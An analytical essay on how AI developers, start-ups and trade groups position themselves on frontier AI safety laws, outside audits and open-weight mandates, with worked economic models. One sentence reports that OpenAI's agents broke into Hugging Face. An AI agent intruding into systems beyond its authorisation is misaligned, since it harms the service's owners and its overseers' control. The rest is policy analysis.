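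In Europe, companies had to decide whether to sign the code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. The code calls for outside evaluation but lets a developer skip it when the model resembles one already considered safe or when no suitable evaluator is available. Industry representatives argued that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially the copyright provisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Mistral, like Meta, published model weights, so open release alone doesn't explain Meta's refusal.

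California legislators tried again with SB 53. In July 2025 they added a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators, but they later removed it, so developers only had to disclose whether they used any. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported, but its position at the time was less direct. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

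New York's RAISE Act was also narrowed before it became law. CSIS reports that the final text dropped a requirement to use outside evaluators, which had met fierce opposition, and a clause that would have covered cheap distilled models. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. It also quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes, boasting that "Big Tech" had tried to kill it. Both accounts can be true, since companies that fight a strict version of a bill may support the milder one that becomes law.

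Illinois then kept the outside audit that California and New York had dropped. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, warned that the state would ask companies for highly subjective safety judgments without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. With a trade group opposing the bill, Google did not have to do so in its own name.

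California's next two bills covered AI auditors. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates auditors' independence and registration. OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September 2026, and Newsom signed them the same day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. Because the legislature had already passed the bills, the endorsement is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would fight for than its testimony in Illinois, which it gave while senators were still voting.

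### The disagreement in Massachusetts

OpenAI and Anthropic differed more clearly in Massachusetts. In July 2026 they backed different versions of a frontier safety bill there, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and public reports on the findings, and it let the attorney general seek civil penalties in court. Axios reported that OpenAI's version had none of these provisions.

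The part about enforcement may be too simple. The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* on S.3178, the bill senators were about to debate, says the attorney general could sue developers that broke the new safety requirement, while a commission would only consider outside audits. If OpenAI endorsed this version of the bill, the two companies disagreed more about independent testing than about whether the state should be able to enforce the law.

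The Massachusetts Senate passed S.3178 on 23 July after two days of debate. The version it passed required independent reviews at least every 120 days, which senators seem to have added on the floor. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, explains how these reviews differ from an Illinois audit. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the required disclosures, so a company with weak guidelines could still pass. The Massachusetts reviewers would judge for themselves whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion in damage.

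Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It had also paid for a poll of 1,264 registered voters, which found broad support for state safety rules and was published three days before the Senate vote (MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026)). The funding is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to spend money on the proposal, though it also makes the poll weak evidence of what voters would choose after hearing both sides.

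OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Its head of US state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He said inconsistent state rules don't make people safer and the reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks. But the 120-day timetable, as Ryan describes it, does not depend on when a company releases a model, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. Any delay would have to come from the staff time spent on reviews or from a company's reluctance to release a model after a bad public report.

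Google sided with OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to closed frontier models and are far above any threshold, so they differ little in the characteristics that predict support for a safety rule. In August, a committee of both chambers still had the bill, and neither the House nor Governor Maura Healey had agreed to the reviews.

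### Why start-ups and investors object to laws that exempt them

Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told Illinois legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Taken literally, this is wrong for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, because SB 315 does not require them to hire an auditor. Start-ups and their investors have better reasons to worry, though some of those reasons were much stronger objections to SB 1047 than they are to the laws that followed.

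They fear that lawmakers will later extend the rules to them, and some bills give them reason to. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would cover a model that cost as little as $5 million in computing if its developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous year. The EU's AI Office can designate models below its usual threshold. But legislators in California and New York narrowed the coverage before passing their laws. Instead, the list of duties for large developers has grown from state to state, starting with publishing a framework, then hiring an auditor every year and, possibly, submitting to a review every four months.

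A successful start-up may also grow large enough for the rule to apply to it. Start-up investors care about this more than most founders do, because a few very large successes produce most of their returns. If a start-up has a 5% chance of passing $500 million in revenue and would then pay $20 million a year to comply, its expected cost is $1 million a year, starting years from now. That is a reason to oppose the law, but a small one unless the duties also make it harder to release models.

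Liability for modified models was the best argument against SB 1047. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Many of the companies they invest in build on open models. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 place their duties on frontier developers (and, in Illinois, on auditors) and have no shutdown clause, so they create little liability risk for a start-up that adapts someone else's model.

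A rule can also affect start-ups through their suppliers. Price increases would probably be small. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue passed on the whole $20 million, a customer that spends $1 million a year would pay $2,000 more. Losing a supplier would cost far more, particularly if an open-weight developer stopped publishing and its users had to move to a closed model. SB 1047 might have led some open-weight developers to stop. A law that requires a safety framework and incident reports gives them much less reason to do so, although one might withhold a particular model after a bad test result.

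### What happens when the duty falls on the downstream firm

Many opponents of SB 1047 argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. That would move the duty from the developer to the firms that build on its models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to work out how the developer and those firms would respond.

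Their simplest version has a regulator, one developer and one downstream firm. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then builds a model and chooses how safe to make it. Finally, the downstream firm adapts it and can make it safer still. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

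Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Downstream firm's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

β₀ is the safety of the developer's model, β₁ is the safety of the finished product, and δ is the developer's share of the revenue. Revenue is r times the safety of the finished product. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work, which rises with the square of the amount a company does, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

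Laufer and colleagues work with r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1. If the companies also split the revenue equally, their formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety | Developer's model | Finished product | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the downstream firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
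| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the downstream firm | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to safety however safe the model already is. If the developer does less, the finished product is less safe and brings in less revenue, so the developer has a reason to do its part. A minimum of 0.49 for the downstream firm removes that reason. The developer can skip safety work entirely, because the downstream firm must make up the difference or leave the market. The downstream firm does nearly all it can afford and stops at 0.49, which leaves the product slightly less safe than it would be without the rule.

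Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the companies divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. A minimum can backfire in this way only if it is below the safety level that the companies would have reached on their own.

The last row shows how both companies can gain from a binding rule. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so each does too little. They would earn more if both did twice as much, but the downstream firm would break a promise to do so. Once the developer has built a model with a safety of 0.50, the downstream firm earns 0.313 by adding its usual 0.25 and only 0.250 by keeping the promise. A rule that binds both companies prevents this, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation. But if the regulator doubled both minimums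 again, to 1 and 2, neither company would make any profit.

In the model, developers have a financial reason to prefer rules on uses, since their profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245 when only the downstream firm has a duty. The model is worse at explaining companies' positions on the state laws. These laws resemble the third row, in which the developer loses and the downstream firm gains, yet OpenAI and Anthropic supported them and a start-up coalition objected. A mild duty would cost the developer little, since a minimum of 0.30 lowers its profit only to 0.185. That could explain a developer's indifference but not its support. The model has no competing developers, so it leaves out any gain from raising rivals' costs. It also assumes that safer products always sell better, whereas a start-up may see an audit of its supplier as paperwork that its customers won't notice.

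### Why large developers want one federal rule

A large developer sells in every state. Suppose ten states each require a $5 million audit. One audit might satisfy all ten laws if they are identical, but the total could reach $50 million if each has different requirements. A federal law that overrides state laws, known as preemption, would remove this cost, but the states could remove most of it themselves by copying one another's laws.

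In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as steps towards harmonised rules, and said it would support preemption of state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework existed. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt common safeguards and Congress later makes them national law. The request that Massachusetts copy Illinois is consistent with this approach.

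In his September statement, Lehane went further and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning. The rules would include common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, and would apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal and noted that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the California bills it now endorsed. The shift on transparency laws was smaller because OpenAI had already supported three of them in June.

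OpenAI has changed its position more often than its business. It asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Axios (2025) wrote that by early 2025 AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China. The September statement came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Lehane cited a recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these factors may have affected its position, but a calculation of compliance costs would not include them.

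Preemption can also lower the standard that companies have to meet, if the federal law is weaker than the strictest state law. OpenAI says it prefers that Congress, not the states, require independent technical assessments, because national rules could settle who is qualified to assess and how to protect sensitive information. That preference is consistent with opposing the Massachusetts reviews. OpenAI's position would be easier to judge if a bill in Congress required equally frequent reviews, because OpenAI could not oppose them on the grounds that state rules differ.

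Anthropic's draft bill raises the same question. It would require registered outside evaluators to review developers regularly, but it would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including the one Anthropic supports in Massachusetts. Baker Botts notes that only the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has large purchase commitments, so it has an obvious interest in knowing that no other federal agency can suspend its product, though it could also want the evaluations.

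### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who call closed developers' warnings about open-weight models regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. According to Axios, these critics argue that rules meant to improve safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

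Lehane replied that national rules should exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, and should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He also argued that public standards and independent checks would reduce frontier developers' power, because those developers already write their own rules.

The exemptions in the state laws passed since 2025 rebut much of the charge that safety rules help large companies hold back smaller rivals. A developer with $100 million in revenue doesn't have to pay for the audits in SB 315 or publish a safety framework under SB 53. If it trains a frontier model, it must still report serious incidents in California, but that should cost far less than an audit, so a large competitor gains little from the requirement. Google's trade group also did not welcome the audits in Illinois, and OpenAI and Google did not want the more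 expensive Massachusetts reviews, as they should have if audits were a useful barrier against rivals. Other large developers that test less have the most reason to fear a strict rule under the Illinois or Massachusetts text.

Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it, and the evidence for this is stronger. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Both SB 53 and RAISE lost their provisions for outside evaluation amid industry opposition. This kind of influence lets companies take credit for supporting rules that change little of what they do, though it doesn't keep competitors out.

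The charge is stronger if lawmakers impose duties that continue after a model's release. A revenue threshold would still protect small companies, but not Meta or other large developers that publish weights, or the start-ups that rely on those weights. SB 1047 would have had roughly this effect without mentioning open models in its main duties, so Lehane's assurance about open weights depends on how Congress words the duty to monitor and withdraw a model.

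## Who would lose if developers had to open their models

No major jurisdiction appears to require developers to publish the weights of a frontier model. Governments do require developers to disclose information about their models, and some companies have objected to that. But companies have not yet had to take a position on a full openness mandate, so any claim about who would oppose one is a prediction.

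### What developers already have to disclose

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. Open models are exempt from only the first two duties, and only if they don't pose "systemic risk", a category that normally covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Act therefore gives developers little reason to open their frontier models.

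A competitor might learn something from the safety framework that SB 53 makes large developers publish, but couldn't use it to run or copy the model. A confidential file given to a regulator would help a competitor only if it leaked. Xu, Wang and colleagues point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026) that information supplied to a regulator need not reach competing developers.

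Some of the clearest objections concern training data. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of the data behind their generative models, and argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Mistral has also kept its training data private. Both companies had published model weights, so they were more willing to release a finished model than to disclose its training data. One likely reason is that a model's weights lose value when a better model comes out, while a good source of data is still useful for training the next one. A list of sources may also help copyright owners decide whom to sue.

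### What a stronger rule could demand

A government could go further by imposing a compulsory licence, which would make a developer let competitors use its model at a price set by a court or regulator. The developer would not have to publish its weights. American antitrust authorities did something similar with patents in 1956, when a settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents without royalties. The price matters most to the developer, because a high one could cover the cost of training the model, while a price of zero would be close to an openness mandate.

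An interoperability duty would require developers to support common formats and interfaces, so downstream firms could switch models with less work. Developers would keep their weights but lose some of their hold on customers.

Governments could also make openness a condition of grants, public computing time and government purchases. Developers could decline, but this would be much harder for a small laboratory that depends on a public supercomputer than for a company with billions of dollars in private revenue.

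### How opening a model helps and hurts its developer

Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model with three companies to work out who would gain or lose from an openness mandate. In it, an incumbent developer sells access to its AI model, and a downstream firm adapts that model into an application. In a second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model of equal underlying quality, and the downstream firm decides whether to switch.

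The incumbent developer moves first and chooses a fee and a level of openness. Openness measures how much the developer's disclosures reduce the work of adapting its model. It combines access to weights with documentation, tools and licence terms, so a closed model with good documentation scores above zero. The downstream firm then decides how much effort to put into its application. More effort makes the application better and increases its use.

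The cost of that effort depends on the period and on the choice of model:

First period: C₁ = cQ₁² ÷ (1 + η₁)

Second period, staying with the incumbent: C₂ᵢ = cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

Second period, switching to the entrant: C₂ₑ = cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + η₁)(1 + η̃₂)]

Q₁ and Q₂ are the downstream firm's effort in the first and second periods, which also equals how much people use the application. The constant c scales the cost. The incumbent's openness is η₁ in the first period and η₂ in the second, and the entrant's is η̃₂.

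The incumbent's first-period openness η₁ appears in the third formula because a downstream firm can reuse public tools and technical information when it adapts another company's model. Xu and colleagues cite a fine-tuning framework that supports both Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and a DeepSeek model built on it. The constant k measures how quickly the firm learns to work with the incumbent's model. For example, a firm that has used Claude for a year knows Claude's typical mistakes and has written tests for them. In the basic version, this experience does not help the firm use another model.

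If the application brings in θ per unit of use and the incumbent's fee is w₁, the downstream firm earns most by choosing:

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) ÷ 2c

In the second period both developers open their models fully, since there is no later period in which openness could cost them a customer, and both charge a low fee. The downstream firm therefore compares only its adaptation costs. It stays with the incumbent if:

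kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The left side is what the firm has learned about the incumbent's model, and the right side is the part of the incumbent's disclosures that also helps with the entrant's model. More openness raises both sides because it encourages use, but it raises the right side faster within the range that Xu and colleagues study. A lower fee raises only the left side.

The incumbent chooses among three strategies. Under "Harvest" it opens its model fully, charges a high fee while it has no competitor, and lets its customer, the downstream firm, leave. It prefers this when learning is slow. Under "Defend" it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to retain the customer. Under "Dominate" it charges a low fee, so the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. The incumbent can then be more open than under Defend without losing the customer.

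### What a mandate would do to each company

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical values of θ = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5, which cuts adaptation costs by 60%. With these values, the incumbent chooses Harvest while k is below about 0.192, Defend up to about 0.237, and Dominate above that. The analysis stops at about 0.267, beyond which even full openness might not persuade the customer to leave.

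At k = 0.20 the incumbent chooses Defend and sets openness at 0.33. The downstream firm keeps 2.5 per unit of use after paying the fee, so its effort is 1.33 × 2.5 ÷ 2, or about 1.67. Multiplying this by k gives 0.33, the same as openness, so the customer only just stays.

A mandate sets first-period openness at 1.5. The incumbent can no longer keep its customer at either fee, so it charges the high one while it can. The outcome under the mandate is the same for every k, because the customer leaves and its experience with the incumbent's model is wasted. These are the totals for both periods, recalculated from the formulas:

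| | No mandate, k = 0.20 | No mandate, k = 0.26 | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's strategy | Defend | Dominate | Harvest |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness | 0.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Incumbent's profit | 7.9 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Entrant's profit | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Downstream firm's profit | 19.0 | 42.7 | 35.5 |
| Benefit to end users | 29.5 | 106.6 | 103.8 |
| Total welfare | 56.4 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

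The mandate reduces the incumbent's profit by about 1% at k = 0.20 and 18% at k = 0.26. The entrant gains in both cases because it wins a customer it otherwise wouldn't have. Below k = 0.192, the incumbent loses nothing because it would have opened its model anyway. Developers therefore have more reason to oppose a mandate when their customers are more firmly tied to their models.

The mandate nearly doubles the downstream firm's profit at k = 0.20 but cuts it by about a sixth at k = 0.26. In the second case, without the mandate, the incumbent keeps its fee at only 0.5 so that the firm will come to depend on it. The mandate removes the reason for that low fee, so the fee rises to 2.5 and the firm's first-period profit falls from 12.2 to 3.9. The entrant's model becomes cheaper to adapt, but this adds only 1.1 to the firm's second-period profit.

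With these numbers, an openness mandate hurts the downstream firm whenever the incumbent would otherwise have chosen Dominate. So not all application firms should be expected to support a mandate, even though it makes models cheaper. Some already benefit, at least for a while, from a developer's efforts to lock them in.

Total welfare falls only if k is above about 0.257, which is a small part of the range. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". At k = 0.25, the downstream firm still loses about 5 under the mandate, but end users and the entrant together gain more than that. At k = 0.20, welfare nearly triples. The example therefore supports a mandate for most values of k at which a mandate has any effect, even though the incumbent always has a reason to resist it.

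### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the incumbent can still charge 2.5 for access after opening its model. Xu and colleagues leave out downstream firms that run the weights themselves and other companies that sell access to the same model. They have in mind a developer like Alibaba, which publishes Qwen weights and charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud. But if a mandate covered weights, cloud providers could offer the incumbent's model without paying to train it, and that competition would push the fee down.

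Competition among hosts could change who gains. The example assumes that running the model costs nothing, so perfect competition would push the first-period fee to zero. The downstream firm would then earn 15.6 in the first period instead of 3.9, and at least 47.3 in total, more than the 42.7 it earns without a mandate at k = 0.26. The incumbent would earn nothing from access. The 18% loss in the table is therefore probably too low for a company like Anthropic that depends on selling access.

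The openness trap also depends on the assumption that experience with one model is worthless with another. A downstream firm that has learned to test one chatbot has surely learned something about testing others. Xu and colleagues allow for this with a second constant, k̂, which works like k but applies to the entrant's model. With the same numbers, the welfare loss disappears once k̂ exceeds about 0.005, and Dominate disappears above about 0.018. Both figures are small compared with a k of 0.26, so the trap requires experience to be almost entirely specific to one model. That seems unlikely for a company like Cursor, which combines models from several developers.

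The trap can also disappear if the downstream firm has ordinary running expenses. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25 and k = 0.26, the mandate lowers welfare if the firm has no extra cost per unit of use, but raises welfare if that cost is 0.25 or 0.50.

Other simplifications favour the mandate. Model quality is fixed, so the prospect of having to give away its next model never deters the incumbent from training it. The entrant also arrives whatever the incumbent does. When Xu and colleagues make entry costly, a mandate can raise welfare by letting in an entrant that would otherwise have stayed out, though it can still lower welfare if entry is cheap. There are only two possible fees, and the downstream firm chooses its effort without considering the next period.

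Nobody has measured k for a real application. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment in which similar teams get different amounts of practice with one model and then adapt either that model or an unfamiliar one to the same standard. Until someone runs it, the numbers indicate which way profits might move but can't be used to predict how hard any particular company would lobby.

### Why milder rules could also meet resistance

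An interoperability duty would raise k̂, because it would let a downstream firm use more of its experience after switching. If k stays at 0.26 and k̂ rises from 0 to 0.05, the incumbent's profit under the formulas falls from 9.5 to 8.1. The incumbent would keep its weights private but lose almost as much as under the mandate.

The downstream firm would lose much more, with its profit falling from 42.7 to 20.1. This is because the incumbent would no longer find the low fee worthwhile and would switch to Defend, with a fee of 2.5 and openness of only 0.32. Xu and colleagues don't claim that a real interoperability rule would do this, and the result again relies on there being only two fees and one competitor. But it suggests that application firms should care about what a developer may charge after the rule takes effect, as well as how easily they can leave.

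Public money can backfire in the same way if it comes without conditions. Xu and colleagues study a subsidy for each unit of model use. When k is 0.185 and the subsidy is 0.5, the incumbent raises its fee from a low 0.8 to 2.5 and cuts openness from 0.64 to 0.38. The downstream firm pays 2.0 after the subsidy, more than twice what it paid before. This happens only if k is between about 0.180 and 0.187, and in other cases a small subsidy can help everyone. Still, it gives governments a reason to attach conditions on both openness and the fee, since a developer bound by only one condition could still raise its fee or become less open.

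### How the definition of "open source" changes what developers release

A government can also encourage openness by exempting open models from obligations that closed ones must meet. It then has to define an open model, and definitions vary widely. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that Singapore's framework expects open-source developers to provide everything needed to retrain the model, including the data. The AI Act does not exempt open-source models that companies charge for. Developers generally prefer a looser definition that accepts published weights even if the licence restricts commercial use, as Llama's does.

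Qiu and colleagues treat the definition as a threshold on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A developer below the threshold pays a penalty p, which could be a fine or the cost of duties that open models escape. The developer's profit is:

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p

The openness of the developer's model is ω, its quality is α₀, and α₁ is the quality of the finished product after a downstream firm improves the model. The developer gets a share δ of the revenue to the extent that its model is closed, and a smaller benefit ε, such as a better reputation, to the extent that it is open. The developer pays α₀ω to document and release the model, and c reflects the cost of running it for customers. The more open the model is, the more the downstream firm improves it.

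Suppose the threshold is 0.2, the companies split revenue equally, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01. A developer with a strong model (α₀ = 1) earns 0.49 minus the penalty if it stays closed, and 0.24 if it opens the model just enough to comply, so it complies only if the penalty exceeds 0.25. A developer with a weak model (α₀ = 0.1) earns 0.049 minus the penalty if it stays closed and 0.046 if it complies, so a penalty just over 0.003 is enough. The strong model is ten times better, but the penalty required to make its developer comply is about 80 times as large.

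The difference comes mostly from how much the downstream firm can improve each model. Opening the weak model lets the firm improve it by 60%, which raises the two companies' combined profit from 0.099 to 0.124. They could split that gain so that both are better off. Opening the strong model lets the firm improve it by only 6%. The firm gains 0.12, but the developer loses 0.25.

A penalty that is too small for the threshold therefore only takes money from the developer, which pays it and keeps its model closed. If the government demands full openness and the penalty is above 0.49, the developer of the strong model loses money whether it opens the model or pays the penalty, so it withdraws the model from the market. In Qiu and colleagues' own model, the companies renegotiate their shares after each change in the rules, which shifts these figures but leads to the same three outcomes.

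This gives developers two reasons to lobby over the definition of openness. A company with a leading closed model may object to the penalty but hardly care about the threshold, because it never intends to meet it. A company that publishes weights but keeps its data private is more concerned about the threshold, because a strict definition would treat its model as closed. The analysis leaves out competition between developers and harm from misuse, so it can't determine what the threshold should be.

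### Why some developers open their models by choice

Companies have released many open models without a mandate, so openness must sometimes benefit them. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to find out when. They followed 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI from July 2023 to October 2025. Each month they counted how many developers on Hugging Face had built on each model. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six items: weights, licence, data, architecture, freedom to fine-tune the model and freedom to run it.

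Greater openness attracted more developers to weak models than to strong ones. A 0.1 rise in the openness score went with roughly 48% higher odds that a developer would choose the median model, but about 19% lower odds for the best model in the sample. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are often too large for developers to run on their own machines, so permission to run them there is worth less.

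They also estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. Later benefits would have to cover the rest. Downstream developers find faults, publish fine-tuning methods and generate data, all of which the company can use to improve its next model. In the data, 100 more downstream developers were associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only Qwen showed a clear short-term gain.

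The long-term benefit is uncertain because Jamison and Yu inferred it from companies' choices. They assume that companies choose the most profitable level of openness, then calculate how large the future benefit must be to explain those choices. If Meta opened Llama partly because its researchers wanted to, this method would count that as expected profit. Jamison and Yu's cost estimates also depend on a value they had to assume. Every model in the sample had downloadable weights, so the differences in openness come from licences, data and documentation. The results therefore provide little evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would gain or lose by releasing the weights of a closed model.

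A developer's position in the race may matter as much as its revenue. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, analyse a contest in which each developer cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. Opening a model brings outside help but also helps rivals. Suppose the leader is at 100 and the follower at 60, and whoever opens gains 5. If the follower opens, the leader gains only 3 from the weaker model and the gap shrinks from 40 to 38, so the follower should open. If the leader opens, the follower gains 20 and the gap shrinks to 25, so the leader should stay closed. This is theory and doesn't test any company's reasons, but it fits with Google's choice to keep Gemini closed and publish the smaller Gemma models.

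Meta has become less open. It made Llama's weights widely available through 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". In April 2026 it released Muse Spark through its own apps and a programming interface, without downloadable weights. One possible explanation is that Muse Spark was closer to the frontier than Llama had been. If so, Jamison and Yu's results suggest that opening it would have attracted fewer extra developers, and Mladenovic and colleagues' model suggests that it would have helped rivals more. Another is that Meta now had access to sell, so the reason Zuckerberg gave in 2024 may no longer have applied.

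Xu and colleagues' analysis of mergers fits Meta's behavior less well. They find that a company that owns both the model and the application, and always uses its own model, should open the model fully because it has no customer to lose. Meta's apps are a large part of its business, yet it kept Muse Spark closed. It may have been considering outside customers, or risks that none of these economic models include.

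### Why an open developer might still resist a mandate

A company that opens its models by choice can change its mind, as Meta did with Muse Spark. In Xu and colleagues' example, a developer with a k of 0.15 opens its model fully and would lose nothing from a mandate today. But if it expects customers to become more dependent on its next model, and k to reach 0.26, it would lose 1.7 out of 9.5 under the mandate. A developer that expects to overtake the leader has a similar reason to object, even if it would benefit from seeing the leader's weights now.

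A mandate might also require companies that already release models to release more than they do now. The user limit in Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 kept Meta's largest competitors from using the model freely, and a law requiring a permissive licence would end that protection. Mistral would have more to lose from having to publish its training data than from having to publish its weights, since it already releases some of them.

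Open developers also attract customers partly because the leading models are closed. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers can't choose Claude, so it may choose Mistral or Qwen. If every developer had to publish its weights, the hospital could download Claude instead. In Jamison and Yu's account, an open developer with a smaller share of downstream developers would also get less help with its next model. Mistral could study Claude's weights, but it isn't clear whether it would gain more than it lost. An open developer with a distinctly weaker model might do better when few other models are open.

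A developer that chooses what to release can hold back a model that performs badly in a safety test. Under a mandate, it would have to publish the weights anyway, break the law or not offer the model at all, unless the law made an exception for dangerous models. Companies with very different business models could oppose a mandate for this reason.

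## Who opposes limits on open-weight models

In July 2026, reports emerged that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. No major AI company seems to have backed the idea in public, not even closed developers, although restricting open-weight models would mainly hurt their competitors. Hundreds of companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed letters defending open models. Anthropic refused to sign but said it opposed a ban too. By early December the government had not imposed one.

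### How Kimi K3 started the dispute

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and scored near the top of industry benchmarks while costing far less than its competitors, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Officials in Washington had been considering limits on Chinese models for about a year. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios, says the Commerce Department drafted rules in the summer of 2025 to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Officials also considered putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host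 Chinese models. Liability might have worked almost as well as a ban, because a cloud provider has little reason to risk a lawsuit over one model when it can offer others.

K3 revived these plans. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, which could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Indian Express. Moonshot attributed the improvements to changes in the model's architecture. On 23 July American and British government testers reported that K3 was significantly weaker at cyber operations than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This made an emergency ban harder to justify, but didn't resolve the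 accusation of distillation.

Start-ups were the first to object as a group. On 22 July more than 200 of them, under the name Little Tech Association, wrote to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They argued that losing access to foreign models would weaken American start-ups and could give the largest AI companies a monopoly. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a second letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", signed by larger companies.

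### What the letter asks for

The second letter asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It doesn't ask for an openness mandate. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that it also doesn't mention China or Moonshot. A company could therefore sign it and still be content with a ban on Chinese models alone.

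Much of the letter is about cost and control. It says open weights let organisations use cheap, specialised models for everyday tasks and pay for frontier models only when they need them. It adds that customers can keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure.

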